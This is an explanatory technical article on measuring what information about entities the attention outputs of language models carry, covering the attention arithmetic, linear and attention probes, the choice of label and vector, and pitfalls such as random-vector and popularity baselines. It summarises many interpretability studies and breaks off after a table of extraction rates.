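# Measuring How Much Information About an Entity Attention Outputs Carry, and the Pitfalls of Probes

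## Attention outputs, entities and probes

A probe is a small statistical model, usually a classifier, that researchers fit to a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. In large language models, researchers often probe for information about an entity, meaning a particular person, place, organisation or work that text can name. Attention layers are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, so a probe on their outputs estimates how much information about the entity the model is passing along at that point. For example, if a sentence names a physicist, researchers can measure how often the probe can tell from the attention outputs that the person is a physicist and not a painter.

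Researchers who study factual recall measure what attention outputs carry about an entity to trace how a fact reaches the answer. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) probed the vectors that attention contributes just before a model writes the second of two related names. The probes distinguished five kinds of relation with 90 to 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

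Others want to predict when a model will hallucinate, or confidently state false facts. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 13B for the birth years of basketball players and measured the length of the vector that attention carried from the player's name to the position where the answer begins. The model answered 6% of questions correctly in the fifth with the shortest vectors and 65% in the fifth with the longest. A probe called KEEN uses the vectors of the entity itself to predict how accurately the model will answer questions about it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) count KEEN among the forerunners of their own detector in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*.

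The same measurement can also show what fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies. When all the training facts of one kind, such as university majors, were new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half for people it had already learned about, and its attention to the names in the questions weakened.

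### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mention is one occurrence of a word or phrase that refers to an entity. It often spans several tokens, and one entity can have many different mentions ("Marie Curie", "Madame Curie", "she").

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on every position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

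h_ℓ(t) = h_ℓ₋₁(t) + attention output of layer ℓ at t + MLP output of layer ℓ at t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream, the running vector at token position t after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in this way. The description is useful for measurement because one can study each term of the sum separately. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalisation does little more than reweight the terms.

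### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At position t, head h does the following.

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vectors by three matrices. This gives a query for position t, and a key and a value vector v_h(j) for every position j up to and including t.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's width. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns these scores into attention weights a_h(t, j), which are positive and sum to 1.
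3. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The result is the head output:

o_h(t) = Σ_j a_h(t, j) v_h(j)

4. It multiplies the head output by its own slice of the layer's output projection, a matrix W_O,h. The result is the head contribution, which is as wide as the residual stream:

W_O,h o_h(t)

The layer attention output is the sum of all head contributions in a layer, and it is the attention term in the residual-stream formula. Software usually stacks the head outputs and multiplies once by a single large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues point out is equivalent to summing the contributions. Terms vary between papers, and Elhage and colleagues call o_h(t) the "result vector" and reserve "output" for the vector after the projection.

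A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The head is two numbers wide, the residual stream three, and there are two source tokens: a start-of-text token and the last token of a person's name. Their scores are 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Let the value vectors be (0, 0.5) for the start token and (5, 0) for the name. The head output is then

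0.8 × (0, 0.5) + 0.2 × (5, 0) = (1, 0.4)

If W_O,h has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the head contribution is (1, 0.4, 0.6).

Suppose the sentence instead names a person with a different occupation, and only the name's value vector changes, to (−5, 0). The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the head output becomes (−1, 0.4) and the contribution (−1, 0.4, −1.4). The outputs therefore distinguish the two people even though the weights are identical.

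### Attention weights and attention outputs

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but the information it retrieves is in its output. A token with a large weight can contribute much less to that output than a token with a small weight. In the toy case, the start token has 80% of the weight but contributes a vector of length 0.4, while the name contributes one of length 1.0.

Real heads often look like this. Many place large weights on the first token of a text, which the literature calls an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five models, the median ratio of the length of the first token's value vector to that of a typical one from the same head was between 0.05 and 0.30. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead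 of the weight.

Length alone doesn't determine a token's contribution, because vectors can cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore score each source token by multiplying its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector relative to the total output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. Within one head the scores sum to 1. In the toy case (first person), the name scores 1.05 and the start token −0.05, so the start token pushes very slightly against the output even though it gets four fifths of the attention. To test the measure, they blanked out the value vectors of the tokens that each candidate measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. The main comparison didn't blank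 out sinks, so raw weights are a poor guide to ordinary tokens too.

A sink with a large attention weight can still contribute substantially to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that take both images and text. In one group of models, the sinks took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image and supplied 3 to 16% of the output's length. In Gemma-4, tokens with the same attention pattern supplied most of the output, and removing them changed its direction considerably. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the vectors.

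Dang and colleagues measured attention weights, which limits what their result can establish. A lower weight on a name means that the head takes a smaller share of the name's value vector, but how much information about the person arrives also depends on that vector. Weights still carry some information about entities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used weights alone to predict how well known a basketball player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on held-out players, though this is a much coarser fact about a player than his team or year of birth.

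### Linear probes

In an invented example, a data set covers 4,000 people, 500 in each of eight occupations, and a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers. The model therefore has 1,024 heads and a residual stream of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. A researcher runs the model on one sentence about each person and stores one head's output at one position. The result is 4,000 vectors of 128 numbers, each labeled with that person's occupation. The model stays frozen from here on.

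A linear probe on these vectors has the form

ŷ = softmax(W x + b)

where x is the head output, W a matrix with 8 rows and 128 columns, and b a list of 8 constants. Each row of W produces a score for one occupation, a weighted sum of the 128 numbers plus a constant. The softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities, and the probe's answer is the occupation with the highest. Fitting the probe means choosing its 1,032 adjustable numbers so as to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct occupation.

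The researcher fits the probe on 3,200 of the people, uses 400 for development choices such as which head to read, and keeps the last 400 for testing. Training accuracy is the share of the 3,200 that the fitted probe labels correctly. Held-out accuracy is the same share among people not used to fit it. If the probe reaches 90% on the training people and 60% on the test people, it labels 240 of the 400 test people correctly, while guessing would get about 50 right, or 12.5%. The 30-point drop comes from patterns the probe learned from the training people that do not hold for the test people, and only the held-out accuracy is useful as a measurement.

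A label is linearly decodable from a vector to the degree that a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples. In the toy head, the sign of the first number separates the two people. But information can be present without being linearly decodable. For example, a label might be "yes" when two numbers in the vector have the same sign and "no" when they differ, with all four sign combinations equally common. The vector fully determines this label, but no linear probe can classify more than three of the four points (±1, ±1) correctly. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low accuracy as ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

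A low probe score also does not mean that the model cannot state the fact. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compared linear decodability with recall in eleven models and 70 relations, such as the one from a place to its continent. They took the model's internal vector at the subject ("Paris"), compressed it to 16 numbers, fitted a linear probe and tested it on unseen subjects. They then fine-tuned the models to replace the old answers with arbitrary labels, so that, for example, every European place became "crab" and every Asian one "zebra", and tested them on held-out subjects. The models extended the new labels better for relations on which the probe had done better before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers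 of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Linear decodability is thus distinct from recall and helps predict how well a model will generalize from fine-tuning.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) fits the same kind of linear classifier separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and scores each classifier on a held-out test set. This is closer to the measurement discussed here than the work of Mehri and Schütze, who did not isolate attention.

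### Attention probes

The term "attention probe" usually means something else. It refers to a probe that contains a small attention mechanism of its own, which it uses to combine the vectors of many tokens into one. For token vectors x_j and a learned query vector q, the probe computes

α_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ_k exp(q · x_k)  and  x̄ = Σ_j α_j x_j

and applies a linear classifier to x̄. The weights α_j belong to the probe, and the model's own attention weights play no part in them. The vectors x_j can be any activations. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they come from the residual stream in the middle of a Google model, and the task is to flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

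Attention probes exist because a linear probe needs a single vector, and averaging over all tokens can hide a signal present in only a few of them. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report gains of up to 23.1 points of ROC-AUC (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) over a linear probe on averaged vectors. The research group EleutherAI got more mixed results. Its eight-head attention probes mostly beat averaging, but on a second collection of data sets they were not clearly better than a probe on the last token alone.

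One could fit an attention probe to attention outputs, but a paper that reports "attention probing" may not include any measurement of attention outputs, so one has to check which vectors the probe was given.

### Where a high score can come from

The invented probe's 60% on people it had never seen has at least four possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model learned in training what these people do and attention carried the fact to the position the researcher read, as studies of factual recall give some reason to expect. The probe may have learned from its 3,200 labelled examples how to work out occupations from the vectors, which is why researchers also fit probes to control tasks with random labels. The name alone may help predict the occupation, because both vary with country, period and sex. A classifier that sees only the name can therefore beat 12.5% without any knowledge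 of the person, and a baseline has to show by how much. Finally, the researcher may have tried all 1,024 heads and reported the best, whose score will be high partly by luck. Any mixture of the four can produce 60%, and the researcher can't tell from the score alone which ones did.

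## Choosing what counts as information about an entity

The invented probe predicts occupations, but researchers use "information about an entity" for at least four targets. Identity is which entity a mention refers to. An attribute is a property of the entity, such as an occupation or a place of birth. Familiarity is whether the model recognises the entity, and amount of knowledge is how many questions about it the model answers correctly. Each target needs its own labels, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

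### One person, four labels

Suppose that the 4,000 people in the invented example include a physicist named Edda Marlow. The model's training text mentions her often, but nearly always in news reports that give her profession and little else. A researcher asks the model for her occupation, birthplace, year of birth, university and spouse, and it gets only the occupation right. Her labels would look like this:

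| Target | Label | Edda Marlow | What a high probe score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One of 4,000 people | Edda Marlow | Vectors for different mentions of one person resemble each other more than they resemble other people's |
| Attribute | One of eight occupations | Physicist | The vectors predict the occupation |
| Familiarity | Known or unknown | Known | The vectors differ between names the model recognises and names it does not |
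| Amount of knowledge | Share of questions answered correctly | 0.2 | The vectors predict how well the model will answer |

A probe can score high on the last target even when the model has little information about the entity. For example, the model has little information about Edda Marlow, and a probe that predicts 0.2 for her is accurate.

A vector can encode a person's identity without their attributes, or the reverse. If each of the 4,000 people had a fixed vector of random numbers, a probe could identify every person without error, but it would guess occupations no better than chance for people outside its training set. If a vector instead stored only the occupation, a probe would get every occupation right but could only narrow a person down to the 500 who share it. Real vectors lie somewhere in between. A model that was never trained on the name Edda Marlow may still distinguish her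 from the other 3,999 people, because none of them has that name.

The choice of target also limits how a researcher can split the data. For targets such as attributes, familiarity and amount of knowledge, the researcher can use an entity-disjoint split, in which no test person appears in the training set. An identity classifier can only be tested on new mentions of people in its training set, because its classes are the people themselves.

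### What the prompt says and what the weights hold

None of the four labels shows where the information came from. In the sentence "The physicist Edda Marlow arrived in Geneva", an attention head can copy "physicist" from a few tokens earlier, and a probe on its output would then find Marlow's occupation even if the model's training text had never mentioned her. This problem especially affects attention outputs because attention moves information between positions.

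Some researchers are interested in information about an entity that exists only in the prompt, so the model's weights can't supply it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses prompts about objects in boxes. One set of probes predicts, for each of 100 objects, which of seven boxes holds it at the end, or that none does. Another set predicts only whether the prompt has mentioned the object. This comparison is useful because a model can register a word without keeping track of where the object is.

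To measure what the weights store about an entity, a researcher has to keep the label out of the prompt. The simplest way is to put every name into the same neutral sentence. The researcher can also add a false occupation ("The painter Edda Marlow") and check whether the probe's prediction changes to "painter". If it does, the prediction is using information from the prompt.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to build examples in which only one source was available. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could name an entity without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of that entity, so that the model had to recall the name from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage and removed a different entity. Probes on the hidden states (the residual stream) then predicted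 which source the model was using. They reached up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that averages performance over the two classes. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so word choice explains some of the probes' performance but not most of it. However, every recall example concerns an entity the model could name without the passage, and no reading example does, so a probe could get part of its score by detecting whether the entity is familiar to the model.

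### Identity

Names and entities do not match one to one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) separates two difficulties. A mention is ambiguous if it can refer to several entities. For example, "Oxford" can mean the city or the university. An entity is variable if its mentions look different, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team.

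They measured ambiguity as the entropy of the entities that a mention refers to in the data:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of its uses that refer to entity i. "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives 0.3 bits. "Oxford" divided 26, 13, 6 and 6 between four entities, which gives 1.7 bits. For variability they took the average edit distance between an entity's mentions, the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer mention.

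The data covered 7,877 entities in about 160,000 sentences, and the five models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B. The vectors were hidden states at the last token of each mention, not attention outputs. In these models, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so Sakata and colleagues entered every sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy. That way, the words that follow the mention had already appeared in the first copy.

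Their score doesn't require a trained classifier. It works as follows:

1. Average the vectors of all mentions of an entity e. The result is the entity's centroid.
2. Assign every vector to the nearest centroid. The vectors assigned to the centroid of e form its cluster.
3. Compute the purity of the cluster, the share of its vectors that belong to its most frequent entity.
4. Compute the inverse purity of e, the share of its own vectors that landed in its cluster.
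5. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

In an example with invented counts, ten mentions refer to Georgia the country and ten to Georgia the US state. Eight of the country's vectors are nearest to the country's centroid and two are nearest to the state's, while all ten of the state's vectors are nearest to the state's centroid. The country's cluster therefore has a purity of 8/8 and an inverse purity of 8/10, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The state's cluster has a purity of 10/12 and an inverse purity of 10/10, which gives an F1 of 0.91.

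Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against ambiguity and against variability and reported the area under each curve. They call it AUC, but it is closer to an average F1 over all levels of difficulty than to the ROC-AUC used for classifiers. These are the results for vectors of 20 numbers:

| Vectors | Ambiguous mentions | Variable mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, each at its best layer | 0.80–0.89 | 0.66–0.84 |
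| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| New random vector for each occurrence | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector for each distinct mention | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Static word vectors | 0.35 | 0.61 |

Layer 0 is the model's input, before any context has reached the mention, so "Georgia" has the same vector whichever Georgia the sentence is about. At this layer, Llama-2 7B does no better on ambiguous mentions than one random vector per mention. By layer 8, it separates most of them. Attention must contribute to this change, since only attention can bring in information from other words in the sentence, but the experiment doesn't isolate its contribution from that of the MLPs.

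The model's score on variable mentions falls after layer 8, and at the last layer it is barely above that of static word vectors. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with identifying the current one. A researcher who tested only the last layer would conclude that the model hardly connects different names for one entity.

On ambiguous mentions, a baseline that assigns a new random vector to each occurrence scores 0.67, which Sakata and colleagues call coincidental. An ambiguous mention has only a few candidate entities, so a vector has few wrong centroids to fall near. GPT-2 scores 0.80, which is 0.42 above the baseline that assigns one random vector to each mention but only 0.13 above this one, the best baseline.

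#### Why random vectors score well in high dimensions

Before these tests, Sakata and colleagues checked how the score depends on the number of dimensions in the vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, the full width of Llama-2 7B, random vectors reached an F1 of 0.99 and the model reached 0.93. With 20 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.01, while the model still scored 0.91. The researchers therefore used 20 dimensions for the rest of the study.

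They attribute the effect to the curse of dimensionality, and a rough calculation shows how it arises here. Each centroid includes the vector that one is assigning. For random vectors of d numbers with variance 1, and n mentions per entity, the expected squared distances are

to the vector's own centroid: d(1 − 1/n)
to another entity's centroid: d(1 + 1/n)

The vector's own centroid is therefore closer than any other given centroid by 2d/n on average, and this gap varies by chance by roughly 2√(d/n). The data had about 21 mentions per entity. With d = 4,096, the gap is 390 and the variation about 28, so nearly every random vector finds its own centroid. With d = 20, both are about 2, so among thousands of other centroids some will be closer by chance. Leaving each vector out of its own centroid would remove the advantage for any d.

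The check matters for attention outputs because their widths differ so much. Random vectors of 100 numbers scored 0.10 and those of 200 scored 0.30, so a head output of 128 numbers could get a modest score from noise alone. Random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of a layer attention output, get nearly the maximum score.

The method of reducing the vectors is also a problem because it uses the entity labels. Sakata and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. In the comparison across widths, they applied it to the models' vectors and to static word vectors, but drew the random vectors directly at each width. A stricter baseline would draw random vectors at full width and reduce them in the same way. This could raise the random vectors' score of 0.01 somewhat, but it wouldn't explain why the model's score rises so steeply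 from layer 0 to layer 8.

#### Identity as the name itself

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured identity by testing whether a model could reproduce a name from a single vector. They took the hidden state at the last token of a mention, inserted it into an otherwise empty prompt with one trained vector that serves as the instruction, and had the model generate text. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The best result for random three-token sequences was 9%, so the models process names differently from arbitrary text. A name's frequency in training text mattered more for reproduction than its length in tokens.

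When the model also had the original sentence in its context, exact matches rose to 93%. The last token's vector therefore often lacks part of the name, and the model can get the rest from the context through attention. The label is the exact text of the mention, so if the model writes "New York City" from a vector taken at "NYC", the answer is counted as wrong even though it identifies the right place. Morand and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

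### Attributes

Attribute labels usually come from a reference source such as the database Wikidata, so the probe score measures how well the vectors predict the truth. If the model has wrongly learned that Edda Marlow is a chemist, and its vectors reflect this, the researcher will count the probe's answer as an error even though the vectors carry what the model learned about her occupation. Labels taken from the model's own answers avoid this problem, but the score then measures how well the vectors predict what the model has learned, true or false. A paper should state which kind of label it uses.

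The label can also depend on the question. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) fits a "fact probe" to the hidden state at an entity's token. The probe must predict the value of the queried attribute, so the correct label for an entity can change with the prompt. This matters for attention outputs because a head at the end of "Edda Marlow was born in" may fetch her birthplace but not her occupation. A low score for occupation at that position would not show whether the model could have supplied it in answer to another question.

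### Familiarity

Measuring familiarity requires a rule for when a model recognises an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that separate known from unknown entities. They asked models about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that a model may guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or fail on the attributes they chose for one it does know. Edda Marlow, for whom the model got one attribute right, would be discarded. Removing such borderline cases makes the remaining entities easier to separate.

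Another way is to choose the entities in advance. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on famous entities, real but obscure ones, and invented names, with 42 of each in four domains. Simple statistics of how concentrated the MLP activations were at the prompt separated famous from invented entities with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens in an athlete's name separated them with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.68, so name length was partly predictive. But famous and obscure real entities were just as easy to separate, so the probes probably weren't only detecting made-up spellings.

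The same experiment gives the clearest real example of familiarity without much knowledge. Brzezinka took five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom a strict judge accepted all five. The counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19 for the models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Yet even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The strict judge could also fail answers that the length limit had cut short. Under a more lenient rubric, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33, so knowledge still rose steeply with model size, while familiarity did not. Predicting which famous athletes a model would get right was also much harder than distinguishing famous names from invented ones, and the results varied with the model and the threshold for a correct answer.

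Familiarity can be a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested probes on 1,200 real Polish entities, spread over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The probes separated real from invented names in all four model families. Among the real names, the probe's score rose with page views in the two families adapted to Polish, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. In one comparison with architecture and size held fixed, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. A familiarity probe may therefore find a sharp boundary between real and invented names in one model and a graded scale in another, so results from one family may not hold for others.

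### Amount of knowledge

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced the KEEN probe, which predicts a model's accuracy from the entity's name alone. The models it tested, from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna 13B, are now old, but the paper is still useful because it compares hidden states, attention outputs and popularity on the same entities.

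KEEN has two kinds of label. For question answering, Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each from Wikidata. The label of entity s is

y_QA(s) = questions about s answered correctly / questions about s asked

The other label comes from FActScore, a method that splits a biography written by the model into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The label is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

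To obtain the input, they gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden state at the last token of the name. They used three neighbouring layers at about three quarters of the model's depth, rescaled every number to lie between 0 and 1 across entities, and averaged the three vectors into one vector z. The probe is

f(z) = σ(θ · z),  σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

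where θ has one adjustable weight for each number in z, and σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Fitting minimises the squared difference between prediction and label. The training, development and test sets held 65, 15 and 20% of the entities and shared none, so the probe couldn't score by remembering individual names.

On the test entities, predictions from hidden states correlated with question-answering accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for attention outputs and 0.49 to 0.59 for MLP outputs. In a linear fit, the predictions account for a share of the variation in accuracy equal to the squared correlation, or 34 to 46% for hidden states and 25 to 40% for attention outputs. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the labels. If a model would answer half of all possible questions about an entity correctly, a label based on five random questions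 has a standard deviation of 0.22, and no probe can predict this noise.

#### The comparison with popularity

A model usually knows more about famous entities, so a probe could do well by estimating fame. Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with each entity's Wikipedia page views, which correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN appears to do much better than this baseline.

Page views are very unevenly distributed, however, and a few very large values can lower an ordinary correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tried a logarithmic version with a threshold. KEEN still had the higher correlation in every case, but for Vicuna's biographies the difference was small, with 0.66 for KEEN and 0.65 for the popularity baseline, up from 0.37 with raw page views. The form of the baseline can therefore affect how much a probe appears to add. In the graded study of Polish entities, Brzezinka tested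 this more directly and found that familiarity scores still helped to predict errors in two models after controlling for domain and the logarithm of page views.

Page views also measure what people read, which may differ from the text a model was trained on. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) offer a way to count entity mentions in that text. They trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and recorded which entities each piece of training text mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Searching for names as strings is less reliable, since "Buffalo" can be a city or a football team. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of string search fell to as low as 27%, while their method stayed above 97%.

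#### Knowledge that answers do not show

KEEN's labels come from the model's answers, so a fact that the model holds but fails to state counts as missing. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For rare facts, linear probes on the internal vectors scored 84%, while the models' answers scored only 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. Ye and colleagues counted an entity as rare if exact string matching found it once in the training text, so some of these entities may have appeared more often under other names.

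KEEN also gives one number for a whole entity. It might predict 0.2 for Edda Marlow without indicating that the model's one right answer is her occupation. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested single facts instead. They asked five models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, and took eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, as weak if at least 25% were, and otherwise as unknown. In three of the models they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. It separated known from unknown facts with a ROC-AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, while popularity alone reached at most 0.60 and question length 0.58. These figures describe only the clearest cases, because the probe's data left out weak facts and included unknown facts only if the model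 had got them wrong all eight times.

#### Whose knowledge the probe measures

Aijaz and colleagues also found that models tend to lack the same facts. Of the facts unknown to one model, 76 to 99% were also unknown to a model from another family, which is 4 to 22 points higher than the share of all facts unknown to that second model. A probe might therefore predict a particular model's failures well by learning only which facts are obscure in general.

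*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. On factual questions, these predictions were about as good as those from the answering model's own hidden states in two of three cases. The two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the questions, so predicting one model's success usually predicted the other's. The paper then scored the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and data set, by about 5%.

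So a model's vectors do contain some information about its own knowledge, but a high score on an ordinary test set is poor evidence of how much. The same control would be useful for KEEN. If a probe on another model's vectors predicted the original model's accuracy on Edda Marlow and the other test entities as well as KEEN does, KEEN's score would mostly reflect how obscure those entities are.

#### Attention outputs in KEEN

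Gottesman and Geva read the attention output at the last layer and the hidden states at about three quarters of the depth, so their comparison changes both the site and the depth. It also sets a single layer's attention output against the accumulated residual stream. The lower correlations for attention outputs therefore don't by themselves show that attention outputs carry less information about the amount of knowledge than hidden states do.

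One of Gottesman and Geva's additional tests helps to separate the effect of depth from the effect of probing attention outputs instead of hidden states. In Pythia 12B and Llama-2 7B, they fitted probes to hidden states from the last three layers, after converting them into scores for the words of the vocabulary. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.63, against 0.64 for both models at the usual depth. Reading hidden states late barely changed the correlations, so depth alone probably doesn't explain why attention outputs scored lower. Depth could still matter more for attention outputs, because each layer produces a separate one, and the last may lack information that an earlier one contained. For Vicuna's biographies, even the last layer's attention output nearly matched the hidden states, at 0.65 against 0.66, though on a much smaller test set. They didn't test attention outputs at three quarters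 of the depth, where the results would have been comparable with those for hidden states.

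## Choosing which attention vector to read

Gottesman and Geva read the last layer's attention output, but a model computes many other attention vectors. For the prompt "Edda Marlow was born in", the invented model computes 1,024 head outputs and 32 layer attention outputs at every token. The researcher's choice of token position, layer and form of the vector matters because an attribute that is easy to read from one vector may be missing from another.

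### Token position

The two usual positions are the last token of the name ("Marlow") and the last token before the answer ("in"). The question comes after "Marlow", so the vectors at "Marlow" are the same whether the prompt asks for a birthplace or a spouse. At "in", the heads can draw on the whole prompt, and a probe on their outputs measures the information that reaches the position where the model answers.

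At an entity's name, fact recall may happen mostly outside attention. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) Pythia 2.8B predicted correctly. In the first two layers, attention combines the name's tokens at the last one. The MLPs that follow compute the sport, and by layer 6 a linear probe can read it from the residual stream with about 90% accuracy. When the team replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages, accuracy fell only slightly.

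One head in layer 16 nevertheless carries the sport at both positions. At the end of the prompt it attends to the name, and at the last token of the name it attends mostly to that same token. A probe built without training, from this head's weights and the model's output weights for the three sports, classified 98% of the athletes correctly. A trained probe on the head's output at the name would probably score well too, but it would be reading the sport that the MLPs had already put into the residual stream at that token.

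This division of labour doesn't hold equally in all models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the GPT models, blocking the early MLPs at the last token of the name did most of the damage to recall. In most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2 3B, blocking the early attention layers was also very damaging. In another test, they corrupted the name, restored the correct internal vectors, and then undid the restoration in the single layer that seemed to matter most. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, this removed only 8% of the recovered effect for attention, compared with 84% for the MLP. They suggest that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. The estimate of how much attention contributes to recall at the name therefore depends on the intervention as well as the model.

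Tokens between the name and the answer are a less promising place to look for identity. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a name in a short prompt and asked it to repeat the name. When they stopped the final position from attending to the name but let it attend to everything else, nearly all the answers were wrong. The other tokens had been able to attend to the name, but generally did not hold a copy that the model could use. The model recovered more names when a short description followed the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", but false descriptions and the vague "a human" helped little or not at all. This test only detects information that the model can use, so a probe might still find traces of the name in other tokens.

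Some studies, such as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, average over all tokens instead of choosing one. This is reasonable for a relation between two words in a short sentence, but for an entity it mixes the few informative positions with many others.

### Evidence that attention carries attributes to the answer

The best-known early evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

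Their first experiment blocked attention from the final position to the name. In a window of 9 layers (5 in GPT-J), they set these attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gave the name a weight of zero. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation ("is owned by") lowered it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to collect information about the relation first and about the entity afterwards.

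To find out what arrives from the name, they converted each layer attention output at the final position into scores for the words of the vocabulary, using the model's own output matrix E:

t′ = argmax(E a_ℓ)

Here a_ℓ is the attention output of layer ℓ. If the top-scoring word t′ is also the model's final answer, they count an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer. For GPT-2 XL, the rates were:

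| Vector at the final position | Extraction rate |
|---|---|
| Attention output, nothing blocked | 68.2% |
| Attention output, only the name's last token and the final position visible | 44.4% |
| Attention output, all tokens outside the name blocked | 31.5% |
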